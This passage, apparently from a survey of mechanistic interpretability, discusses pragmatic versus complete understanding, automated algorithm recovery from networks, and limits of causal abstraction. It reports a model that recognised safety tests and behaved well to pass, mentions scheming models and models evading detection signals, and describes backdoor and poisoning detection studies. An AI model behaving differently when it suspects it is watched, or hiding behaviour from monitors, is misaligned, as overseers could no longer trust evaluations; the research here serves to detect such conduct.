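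In the main example, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers found a direction in its activations related to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know the algorithm the model uses to recognise a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this simple intervention had worked better than more complex methods.

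The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of active features. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers learned little from this, because they didn't know what a somewhat lower error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier using a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false. They say they can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed, and they don't think it should stop.

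This is a strong case for judging tools by results, but researchers still have to identify something about the model. The 8% figure is informative only if the direction represents awareness of being tested. If subtracting it also made the model more reckless in general, the same result would mean something different. The claim that a direction represents this awareness is much smaller than a claim to have found the complete algorithm, and researchers can check it with simpler experiments, such as subtracting unrelated directions of the same size.

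### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal opinion, defended the more ambitious goal a few days later. He compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the picture may be misleading. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. This would help most when behaviour fits more than one explanation, for example when a model that behaves well might be scheming, or hiding aims of its own. Gao also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from today's.

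Gao sees real progress towards this goal. A 2022 circuit for choosing the right name in a short story contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the MLP layers. His team's recent circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because the team gets these circuits by training new models with sparse connections. The team's work shows that some networks have simple explanations, but Gao only guesses that his methods will extend to existing networks.

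One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If Gao would settle for good but uncertain arguments, the reader saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that practical signals may lose their value with use. Developers who train or select models using such a signal may end up with models that hide what it was meant to detect, and a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

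A mathematician raised the possibility that every small region of a model's inputs might have a good explanation, but that no single explanation covers all the regions. The question would then be how the local explanations fit together, and it would be a mistake to ask for the one algorithm that the network runs.

Both camps want researchers to continue with several approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both posts, says each is right about something important but also misses something. Goodfire, which led the work on VPD and has a commercial interest in the answer, is more confident. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that people can build the most advanced AI systems to be understandable.

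The enumeration by Méloux and colleagues bears on both posts, though neither discusses it. A user with a specific question doesn't need a unique explanation if all the explanations that pass give the same answer. In the small network described above, all twelve mappings place AND in the same neuron. This answers where the network computes AND, at least among the 56 formulas, even though the full explanation isn't identifiable. It is still unclear where the network computes OR.

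Whether a model is scheming is also a specific question, so the same standard could apply to it. Researchers established the agreement about AND by listing every candidate, though, and in a language model they can compare only the explanations they have found. One they haven't found might pass the same tests and give the opposite answer.

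## Automated search for the algorithm, tested where the answer is known

In the what-then-where order, researchers propose an algorithm and then test it. They still proposed algorithms by hand when Méloux and colleagues published their counts in 2025. Several groups have tried to automate this step with methods that turn a network into a program. The clearest test of such a method is a network whose algorithm researchers already know.

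### Building a network around an algorithm

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation determines which positions in a sequence each position takes information from, and "aggregate" averages that information. Together they correspond to an attention head, while element-wise operations, which change the value at each position separately, correspond to MLP layers. For example, to find the most frequent letter in "abaa", a program can select every position and average, which gives 3/4 for a and 1/4 for b, and then output the letter with the larger share.

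In 2023 Lindner and colleagues presented Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the program determines the weights, researchers know what every part of the network is for. Sun and Toneva used Tracr to build the sorting and counting networks described in the previous section. They note that in compiled transformers, unlike ordinary ones, each position attends only to the positions the program selects, and that the compiler often uses more layers than the program needs. They therefore used a 2024 method to convert the compiled networks into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks.

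Researchers can also plant an algorithm through training. They assign each of its variables to a part of the network, then train the network until interchange interventions on each part have the effects the algorithm predicts. Sun and Toneva list a ready-made test set of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs and their compiled transformers.

If a method can't recover an algorithm that researchers planted, we have little reason to trust it on a network that nobody understands. Success is weaker evidence, because planted algorithms tend to be tidier than learned ones. Parameter decomposition, for instance, recovered all the known mechanisms in toy models but lost much of a language model's performance. More than one algorithm can also fit the same network, as with the handmade XOR network, so a method that returns a different program from the planted one may still be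 correct.

### Programs from small recurrent networks

An early automated method came from Max Tegmark's group at MIT. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It takes examples of a task and produces Python code in four steps:

1. Find the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly.
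2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs.
3. Translate its hidden states into bits or whole numbers.
4. Find short formulas that describe how these values change and what the network outputs.

The second step is needed because many sets of weights give the same outputs and training ends at an arbitrary one, so the weights look random. We can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. When the network's update rule is linear apart from a constant, MIPS transforms the hidden state so that its numbers affect each other as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. In *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024), a thesis that covers the same work, the simplified program for adding up the last five numbers has fewer terms than the unsimplified one, and all its variables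 are whole numbers.

The third step looks for patterns in the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, which can represent two bits, here the output digit and the carry digit. In a network that adds the last two numbers it has read, the states formed a slanted grid, which represents a pair of whole numbers. In a one-dimensional example, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so they represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.

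The clusters have no labels, so MIPS tries every way of assigning bits to them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10¹³ for four, which limits this part of the method to very small states.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, so together they solved 43. For binary addition, MIPS rediscovered the ripple adder, the standard procedure that adds one pair of digits at a time and carries.

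These figures are for favourable conditions. The benchmark contains only tasks that the recurrent networks could learn perfectly, and MIPS selected which networks to interpret, starting with the smallest. A program counted as correct if it solved the task, so the score does not directly test whether the network uses the program's intermediate steps.

Translating every hidden state into bits or whole numbers makes the search manageable, but it excludes other ways of storing information. The modular addition networks, for example, stored numbers as points on circles. MIPS could list those points in a table, but a circle of 113 points is neither a grid nor a set of bits, so it would probably miss the trigonometric algorithm.

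### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Since 2023, several groups have trained or designed systems to recover RASP programs from networks that Tracr compiled. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried the harder case of small transformers trained in the usual way. They used a version of RASP called D-RASP, which keeps the weighted averages that real attention computes.

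They first translate the whole network into a D-RASP program. They prove that a transformer with GPT-2's design has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, provided that a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. The program has a separate variable for each route by which information about symbols or positions can travel through the network. Most of these variables are easier to read than raw activations because each of their entries stands for a particular symbol or position.

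However, the program can be enormous. In a network with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the MLP layer then doubles the total. The number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. Since each head can compare any two variables, the full program has 16,201,616 lines.

The next stage shortens the program by using training to find lines that can be removed with little effect on the output. It also replaces the remaining matrices, where possible, with simple operations from a library, such as "find the same symbol" or "look one position back". Decompilation counts as successful if the program and the network agree on every prediction for at least 90% of inputs. Three of the 16,201,616 lines were enough to find the most frequent symbol, and they do the same thing as the RASP program for "abaa".

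Another program copies a sequence with no repeated symbols, using the same two-step lookup that Christensen and Smith recovered from a small transformer. If the sequence is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the last symbol written was 23, the program finds the position after 23 and writes the symbol there, 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

A third program checks nested brackets with a maximum depth of four. Averaging gives it the share of each symbol, not the count. But each sequence begins with one start marker, so the program can use the marker's share as the unit for one symbol. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share.

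Huang and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 150. Whether a network still worked on the longer sequences was a good predictor of whether they could decompile it. The table covers the best network for each task.

| Tasks | Decompiled, of those that worked on longer inputs | Decompiled, of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
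| 17 formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

They attribute the failures in the last column to the networks themselves, which probably use heuristics that no short program captures. That is plausible, since a network that has learned a general rule should be able to apply it to longer inputs. They also tried matching six other networks only on the short sequences, where these networks were nearly perfect. They could then decompile three of the six, but the programs for the other three matched the networks on almost no inputs.

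The five failures in the middle column are harder to explain this way. For nested brackets, decompilation worked at maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at 3, because no linear operation could replace the depth-3 network's layer normalisation. A rule for depth 3 is no more complicated than one for depth 4. The network may have learned something different, or it may use a simple rule in a form that D-RASP can't express.

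For each task, Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. In the next table, a "circuit" is the set of connections that remained after pruning.

| Task | Networks decompiled, of 10 | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent symbol | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Find the more common bit | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sort numbers | 10 | 1 | 2 |
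| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, no symbol repeated | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy, no pair of symbols repeated | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy in reverse, no symbol repeated | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Three interleaved "more common bit" tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the networks use different circuits but run the same program. This is possible because a program describes what a network computes but not which head or layer computes it. The result is encouraging because it may be easier to identify what a network computes than where it does so. But part of the agreement may come from the method, which rewrites every network in the same language using the same library. The result can also depend on how strongly the method favours short programs.

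The 90% test compares only outputs, so a program can pass it and still be incomplete, like the six-part pronoun circuit. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program because its training data is so varied. They suggest it might contain short programs for individual tasks, but nobody has yet tested this idea with their method.

### Training a language model to read weights

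A language model can propose any algorithm it can describe, so the search doesn't require a fixed programming language. The model's training narrows the search instead, by making some algorithms more likely to be proposed than others.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. They first tested whether the model could predict a transformer's output from its weights and an input. Each training step used a different transformer, so memorising the answers would not help.

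The language model learned to multiply a list of numbers by a matrix, but when it computed a whole MLP layer in one pass, its accuracy plateaued at 45%. A classifier that ignored the layer's weights scored about the same, and the language model had learned this shortcut. Kabra and colleagues then split the computation into five passes, one for each set of multiplications, and used ordinary code for the steps in between. Accuracy rose to 99% on new networks.

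This shows that a language model can extract usable numbers from weights, but it is only simulating the network, which ordinary code can do exactly. The simulation doesn't explain the network, because it doesn't produce a shorter procedure that a person could read.

In the second part of the study, the language model answered 17 fixed questions about a network's weights, such as whether it has dead neurons. Kabra and colleagues trained the language model on networks with harmless defects and tested it on networks with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The probability that a backdoored network got a higher suspicion score than a clean one was 0.93 for a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds. Guessing would give 0.5.

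A detector based on hand-picked statistics did slightly better than the language model on the standard kind of backdoor in that mixture. On the other three kinds, the detector scored between 0.45 and 0.80, while the language model scored at least 0.74. The language model is therefore the safer choice when the kind of backdoor is unknown. However, at the setting where it caught 94% of networks with the standard backdoor, it also flagged about a fifth of clean networks.

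Starting from the version that could simulate networks lowered the overall detection score from 0.81 to 0.73. This suggests that the detector depends mostly on statistical signs of tampering. Kabra and colleagues say that it finds correlates of backdoors rather than the mechanism. It can answer only set questions from a small list of answers, so it could not report an unfamiliar algorithm even if it found one.

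### General-purpose models as decompilers

Soon afterwards, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could read and write the weights of small networks without special training. They called this weight-space programming. In one reply and without tools, the model wrote a network with 20,486 weights that plays a version of the video game Breakout.

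Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the main experiments and used the Breakout network as a test with a known answer. They gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the network's weights and the game's rules and source code, and asked for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network or simulate the game.

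Both programs gave the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also matched the design Astra described when it wrote the network. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. The models also wrote matching programs for three weaker networks, reproducing their mistakes, so they did not simply write a good Breakout program from memory.

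This is a complete success on an easy kind of network. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, with a typical size of 10. In a network trained on the same game by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are in use, with a typical size of 0.08. Like Tracr, language models write networks in which each unit has a clear function. But when Astra wrote classifiers for handwritten digits without access to the images, they were right about 50% of the time, compared with 82% for simply comparing each image with average images and 97% for a trained network. Recognising digits probably doesn't reduce to a few clean rules, and methods that look for such rules would miss much of what the trained network does.

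The models recovered much less from trained networks. Both named the right game for all four networks in all three runs, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But Goworek and colleagues found that most of the useful information was in the first layer, which shows where each kind of object appears on the board. A person can see the same thing in a heatmap of those weights. When the researchers trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does, and often named a familiar game whose rules didn't fit.

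Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same tendency with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text and had no tools. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small images of vehicles and animals, as the training data for two networks. But it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it described a very accurate classifier of satellite images as one for animal photos.

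Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network, which moved the four vehicle classes to new positions. The model still inferred from the last layer's weights that those four outputs belonged together, but it named them from memory, using the usual order, and got them all wrong. Most of these results come from single runs of one model. Ahmed also notes that the game experiments gave the model more help, because the prompt explained what each kind of input represented.

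Network size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The evidence on language models is mostly about detecting that something is wrong. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two small language models was sycophantic, but succeeded on all three pairs when it could inspect their attention. Astra did better in a study by Goworek and colleagues of models that someone had poisoned. It picked out one such model in 10 of 10 runs and another in 7 of 10, but never identified the trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

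A language model's prior therefore helps most when the right answer resembles something in its training data. This makes it poorly suited to the original problem of finding algorithms that nobody had listed. Shuffled weights and reordered outputs are useful controls because they show how much of an answer comes from the network and how much from the language model's memory.

### A new procedure for a known map

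In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) extracted an unlisted algorithm for a combinatorics problem from a trained network, although people did the interpreting. A Dyck path is a sequence of equally many up-steps and down-steps that never goes below its starting level, and it can be written as a string of ones and zeros. The zeta map pairs each Dyck path with another and links two definitions of a family of polynomials called the q,t-Catalan numbers. Mathematicians already had several algorithms for the map.

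The researchers trained a transformer on all 742,900 Dyck paths with 13 up-steps. They reduced it to one encoder layer, which reads the input, and one decoder layer, which writes the output, with a single attention head in each. It still learned the map perfectly or almost perfectly.

Three observations suggested how the model worked. The decoder attended first to the highest positions in the path, then to neighbouring positions further down. It did not attend to up-steps, and blocking attention to them reduced accuracy by less than 1.5%. A linear probe recovered the level of each position from the encoder's activations with 84% accuracy.

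The researchers used these clues to write an algorithm they call the scaffolding map. It starts at the peaks, where an up-step is followed by a down-step, and works outwards and downwards from each. At every level, it copies the symbols it has reached, from right to left. For the path 110100, the positions have levels 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the peaks are at positions 2 and 4.

| Level | Positions reached, right to left | Symbols written |
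|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

The output is 110010. Huang, Jackson and Lee prove that the algorithm gives the zeta map for Dyck paths of every length, apart from a convention about reading direction. In a July 2026 talk, *From Black Box to Bijection*, they say that, to their knowledge, it is the first new algorithm of its kind found by interpreting a neural network.

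The discovery is real but modest. The map was already known, but the procedure is new. The procedure effectively reads the positions in order of level, from highest to lowest. The researchers acknowledge that this resembles sweep maps, an existing family of descriptions, but they organise the work around the peaks.

The proof also doesn't show that the network runs this algorithm. Huang, Jackson and Lee say the network seems to use a "fuzzy" version, and that even small models may learn different solutions from different random seeds. This hardly matters to a mathematician, because the algorithm is correct whether or not the network uses it.

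The researchers hope to use the same approach on the open problem of finding an explicit rule that pairs up Dyck paths so as to swap two of their numerical properties. They have no known map to train a network on. For paths with only eight up-steps, the number of pairings that make the swap has 435 digits, and a network trained on an arbitrary pairing may have no simple rule to learn.

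## Why an unrestricted mapping fits any algorithm to any network

When Méloux and colleagues counted rival explanations, they let each variable of an algorithm occupy only a group of neurons. Under this rule, most of the candidate formulas for a small XOR network failed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the rule in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that with any mapping allowed, and under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. In experiments, they also fitted algorithms to untrained networks with random weights.

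### The theorem and its assumptions

The mappings in the theorem work on one layer at a time. A reversible function φ turns the layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. The researcher gives each variable its own coordinates and leaves the rest unused. Swaps work as they did with the rotations in the first section, except that φ replaces the rotation and its inverse, φ⁻¹, replaces rotating back. Unlike a rotation, φ can bend and cut up activation space in any way, as long as no two states end up in the same place.

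For a given layer, let f(x) be the state on input x, and let g(h) be the answer that the later layers give when the state is h. The theorem assumes the following:

- One can list the possible inputs one after another, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs give different states. If x ≠ x′, then f(x) ≠ f(x′).
- The later layers can reach every answer. For each answer y there is a state h with g(h) = y, without a tie.
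- The algorithm fits into the network, with one neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so g(f(x)) is the right answer for every x.

The second and third assumptions are the least obvious. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, ignoring rounding errors. A ReLU network can map different inputs to the same state, but they found no such pair among the 1.28 million inputs they tried on one of their trained networks. The third can fail in a language model if some words can never be its top prediction, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

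The last assumption requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, so nobody can use the theorem to fit a multiplication algorithm to a network that adds. The theorem still leaves open how the network gets its answers, which interventions were supposed to determine.

### A four-input example

Suppose a network copies two binary inputs, x and y, into a hidden layer and then feeds the copies to the handmade XOR network. The hidden layer only copies the inputs, but we can make it appear to run the first step of "(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)" by mapping the variable V = (x AND NOT y) to it.

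Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let φ send the state for input number i to the pair (i, i). V gets the first coordinate and counts as true when that coordinate is 3. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, and the algorithm requires these answers:

| Source | Base (0, 0) | Base (0, 1) | Base (1, 0) | Base (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
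| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the diagonal, source and base are the same, so the network gives its ordinary, correct answer. The other twelve swaps produce pairs, such as (3, 1), that never occur in an ordinary run, and φ⁻¹ can send these pairs to any states not already in use.

For (3, 1), the algorithm requires a 1. The XOR network's output is above one half whenever the two numbers it receives add up to between 0.5 and 1.5, so we can map (3, 1) to the state (0.3, 0.4). For (1, 3), the algorithm requires a 0, so we can map it to (0.1, 0.1). Infinitely many states give each output, so we can assign each of the twelve pairs its own state and keep the mapping reversible. With this mapping, all 16 swaps agree with the algorithm.

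The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of any variable. The spare neuron in each layer carries the values of earlier variables forward. For each combination of values that only a swap can produce, the mapping assigns a state from which the later layers give the required answer. There are always enough states, because there are only countably many combinations, while every suitable state is surrounded by a continuous region containing uncountably many others.

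Such a mapping is a lookup table. Filling it in requires knowing in advance which answer the algorithm requires and how the later layers respond to each state, so the mapping itself carries out the algorithm's computation. A rotation is far more constrained, and in this example no rotation of the two coordinates passes all 16 swaps.

Even an unrestricted mapping cannot put V in the hidden layer of the handmade XOR network. As the first section noted, that layer has the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0). This violates the second assumption, and no mapping can give different outputs for identical states.

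### Algorithms fitted to random networks

A mapping may exist without anyone being able to find it. To test whether mappings can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The first keeps the neurons as they are and searches for the best way to group them. The second is linear, in effect a rotation. The third is a reversible neural network, which they could make more flexible by adding layers or widening them. They trained the linear and non-linear mappings to make the network agree with the algorithm after swaps, then measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new examples.

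The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. With linear mappings, the algorithm that compares the items within each pair fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as previous work had found. With a non-linear mapping, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The linear results alone suggest that the network makes the comparisons early and no longer stores them separately by the third layer, but this conclusion depends on the kind of mapping.

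The most flexible mappings also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

For one algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, although the theorem implies that a perfect one exists if its assumptions hold. The algorithm's only variable stores the first of the four items, and all the comparing happens at the end. A non-linear mapping trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million, it did not get above 55% even on the training data, probably because it lacked the capacity for such a large lookup table.

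The table was also hard to learn because of how the network represented its inputs. In the third layer, the closest states with the same comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for states with different results. Training had apparently pushed together inputs that the network didn't have to distinguish. Limiting the mapping's size can therefore still rule out some algorithms, but which ones depends on that size as well as on the network.

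The second task, indirect object identification, was to choose the right name in a short story. For example, if a story introduces Juana and Kristi and then Kristi gives something to someone, the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and outputs the other person's name.

The researchers tried to fit this algorithm to Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models never learn the task, even after full training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less well than when their weights were random. The researchers suggest that the states of small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information harder for a mapping to extract.

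The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A likely explanation is that the mapping learned to solve the task itself. A swap between two different stories usually creates a new combination of coordinates, even when the variable has the same value in both. The mapping can send this combination to a state that produces the right name, so the answer the model would have given by itself has little effect on the result.

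The complexity of the mapping needed for a good score was more informative than the score itself. The largest model started to do the task around training step 3,000, but a mapping with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training, and one with four layers did nearly as well apart from a dip at step 1,000. Mappings with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. The linear mapping came close only for the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Simpler mappings also gradually caught up on the equality task. Training therefore seems to put the variable into a form that is easier to read and change, even though a flexible enough mapping could find it from the start.

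Failing to find a mapping is also weak evidence. In one of five further training runs of the largest model, the researchers found no good mapping even though the model had learned the task. They attribute this to how they trained the mapping, because they had little computing power to tune that training. Some of their successful mappings made no progress for thousands of steps before suddenly improving.

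### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can avoid the theorem by allowing only linear mappings, but they will then miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. If they allow every mapping, every algorithm for the task fits. Between these extremes, they have to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no established principle for choosing the balance.

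It is unclear how much a linear mapping misses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a clear non-linear case, which Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction in activation space, and the order of magnitude along that direction gives the symbol's position in the sequence. If a symbol appears twice, the same direction stores both positions. Researchers also reported that a model trained on games of Othello stored the board non-linearly, but later work disputed this. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly.

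That last point is only somewhat reassuring, because most searches in language models have assumed linear storage and so were unlikely to find a counterexample. However, linear mappings are less restrictive than they may sound. For example, the modular addition networks store numbers as points on circles. A circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate, so a variable can consist of two coordinates, a cosine and a sine.

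Researchers had faced the same choice with probes, and debated for years how complex a probe should be without reaching agreement. The experiments on random networks show that interventions have this problem too, although they had seemed to avoid it. A flexible mapping can supply computation that the network lacks when it changes a state, much as a flexible probe can when it reads one.

### The argument about stones and programs

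Philosophers had a similar dispute decades earlier about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. One simple answer is that an object runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that they occur in the order the program requires. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this answer makes computation trivial, because almost any object would then run almost any program.

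Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a stone in the sun has a different temperature in each of four successive minutes. If we label the first and third temperatures "A" and the second and fourth "B", the stone has run the program. With other labels, it would have run any other four-step program. If implementing a program requires only such a labeling, then saying that a brain computes something tells us almost nothing about the brain.

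David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels describe only what happened to the stone. A program also determines what would have happened in other cases, such as starting in B or receiving a different input. An object that implements the program must behave as the program would in those cases too, and nothing about the stone ensures that it would. A program's state usually has several components, and Chalmers also required the object to have a separate part for each, with the parts affecting one another as the components do.

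Interchange interventions test the first of these requirements by showing what the network would do if a variable had the value it takes on another input. The theorem guarantees a mapping that passes all such tests, including those that change several variables at once. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* therefore treats the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because it holds even under conditions that many philosophers expected to block such arguments.

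However, the theorem is weaker than Putnam's and Searle's claims in two ways. First, it applies only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer on every input, which a stone does not. Second, it covers only activations produced by actual inputs. If someone sets the activations to other values, the network's behavior might not match the algorithm's.

Chalmers's requirement of separate parts is a better defence. In the four-input example, V has its own coordinate, but that coordinate depends on both neurons, so V is not in a separate part of the network in the ordinary sense. If only neurons and groups of neurons count as parts, the theorem no longer applies. But this rule also excludes cases that most researchers would accept. In the trained network for hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues found the two comparisons only after a rotation. If rotated coordinates can count as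 parts, we face the same dilemma as before, because we need a reason to exclude more complicated coordinates.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses two circuits to illustrate the problem. Both have four binary inputs and solve the hierarchical equality task. The first compares inputs 1 and 2, compares inputs 3 and 4, and then compares the two results. The second also compares inputs 1 and 2, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no component that compares inputs 3 and 4. We can still recover the result of that comparison, because inputs 3 and 4 are equal exactly when the circuit's two components have the same value.

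With this relabelling, the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm, but intervening on it is more complicated. We can make the algorithm treat inputs 1 and 2 as different by changing one variable, but in the second circuit we have to set one component to "different" and also rewrite the other's rule so that it outputs "true" whenever inputs 3 and 4 differ.

The paper tentatively accepts this as a real implementation, since anyone who makes these changes can control the circuit as the algorithm predicts. It suggests that the mapping may instead lack explanatory value. This keeps the definition intact, but researchers can then learn much less about a network from a perfect fit than they have usually hoped.

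### Ways to limit the mapping

An explanation should help people predict what a system will do in new cases. The paper gives the example of a child who can solve the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also solve the task with arrows. A lookup table for shapes and faces doesn't support that prediction. This suggests fitting the mapping on one set of inputs and then testing it, unchanged, on inputs of a different kind.

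Sutter and colleagues ran a test like this on the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In their main experiments, the test stories were new but could reuse names from the training stories. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the model with random weights. On the trained model, the non-linear mapping still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

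This is good evidence that the mapping found something the model had learned, and it shows that a flexible mapping can be informative. But it comes from one model size and one algorithm. Nobody applied the same test to a rival algorithm, which might have passed too. The result also depends on how new the test inputs are. With random weights, the scores stayed perfect when the stories changed and fell only when the names changed.

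Some evidence suggests that linear mappings help with prediction. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Huang and colleagues (not the group that decompiled transformers) used them in 2025 to predict how language models would handle variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, models got a variant right when they matched it to a procedure they already used.

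Comparing the trained network with a random one provides another check, as it did for sparse autoencoders, but it somewhat disadvantages the trained network. A transformer with random weights keeps all its inputs distinct, which suits a lookup table, while training may discard or compress information the task doesn't need. The smallest Pythia models scored lower after training, which the researchers attribute to a similar effect. If they are right, subtracting the random score from the trained one could be misleading.

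A control on the same network avoids this difficulty. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, to learn how much of its accuracy might come from the probe itself. Arora and colleagues later applied the idea to causal abstraction. If a mapping can fit an arbitrary pattern as easily as it fits the proposed algorithm, its fit to the algorithm is weak evidence that the network implements that algorithm.

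Researchers can also limit the complexity of the mapping directly. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise choosing a trade-off between accuracy and complexity case by case. Even linear mappings need checking, because they may also learn part of the task. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

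Researchers could report IIA for mappings ranging from linear to very flexible, on both trained and random networks. This would have exposed the problem with the eight-layer mapping at once, but it would not always settle a choice between two algorithms. If one fits 90% of swaps with a linear mapping and the other fits 99% with a two-layer mapping, we need to know how much extra accuracy justifies adding a layer. The number of layers is also a rough measure of complexity, because it depends on the kind of network used for the mapping.

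*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that the right restriction on the mapping may differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task, and that finding it will probably require knowing how the system learns. A mapping that uses the system's own way of storing information is more likely to work on new inputs than one imposed from outside.

Sun and Toneva treat a good fit as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network runs an algorithm. Their method, Congruity, needs no mapping from variables to states, but its results still depend on how networks store information because its similarity measure is linear. Two networks that held the same variables in different non-linear forms could look unrelated.

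## How hard the search is in principle

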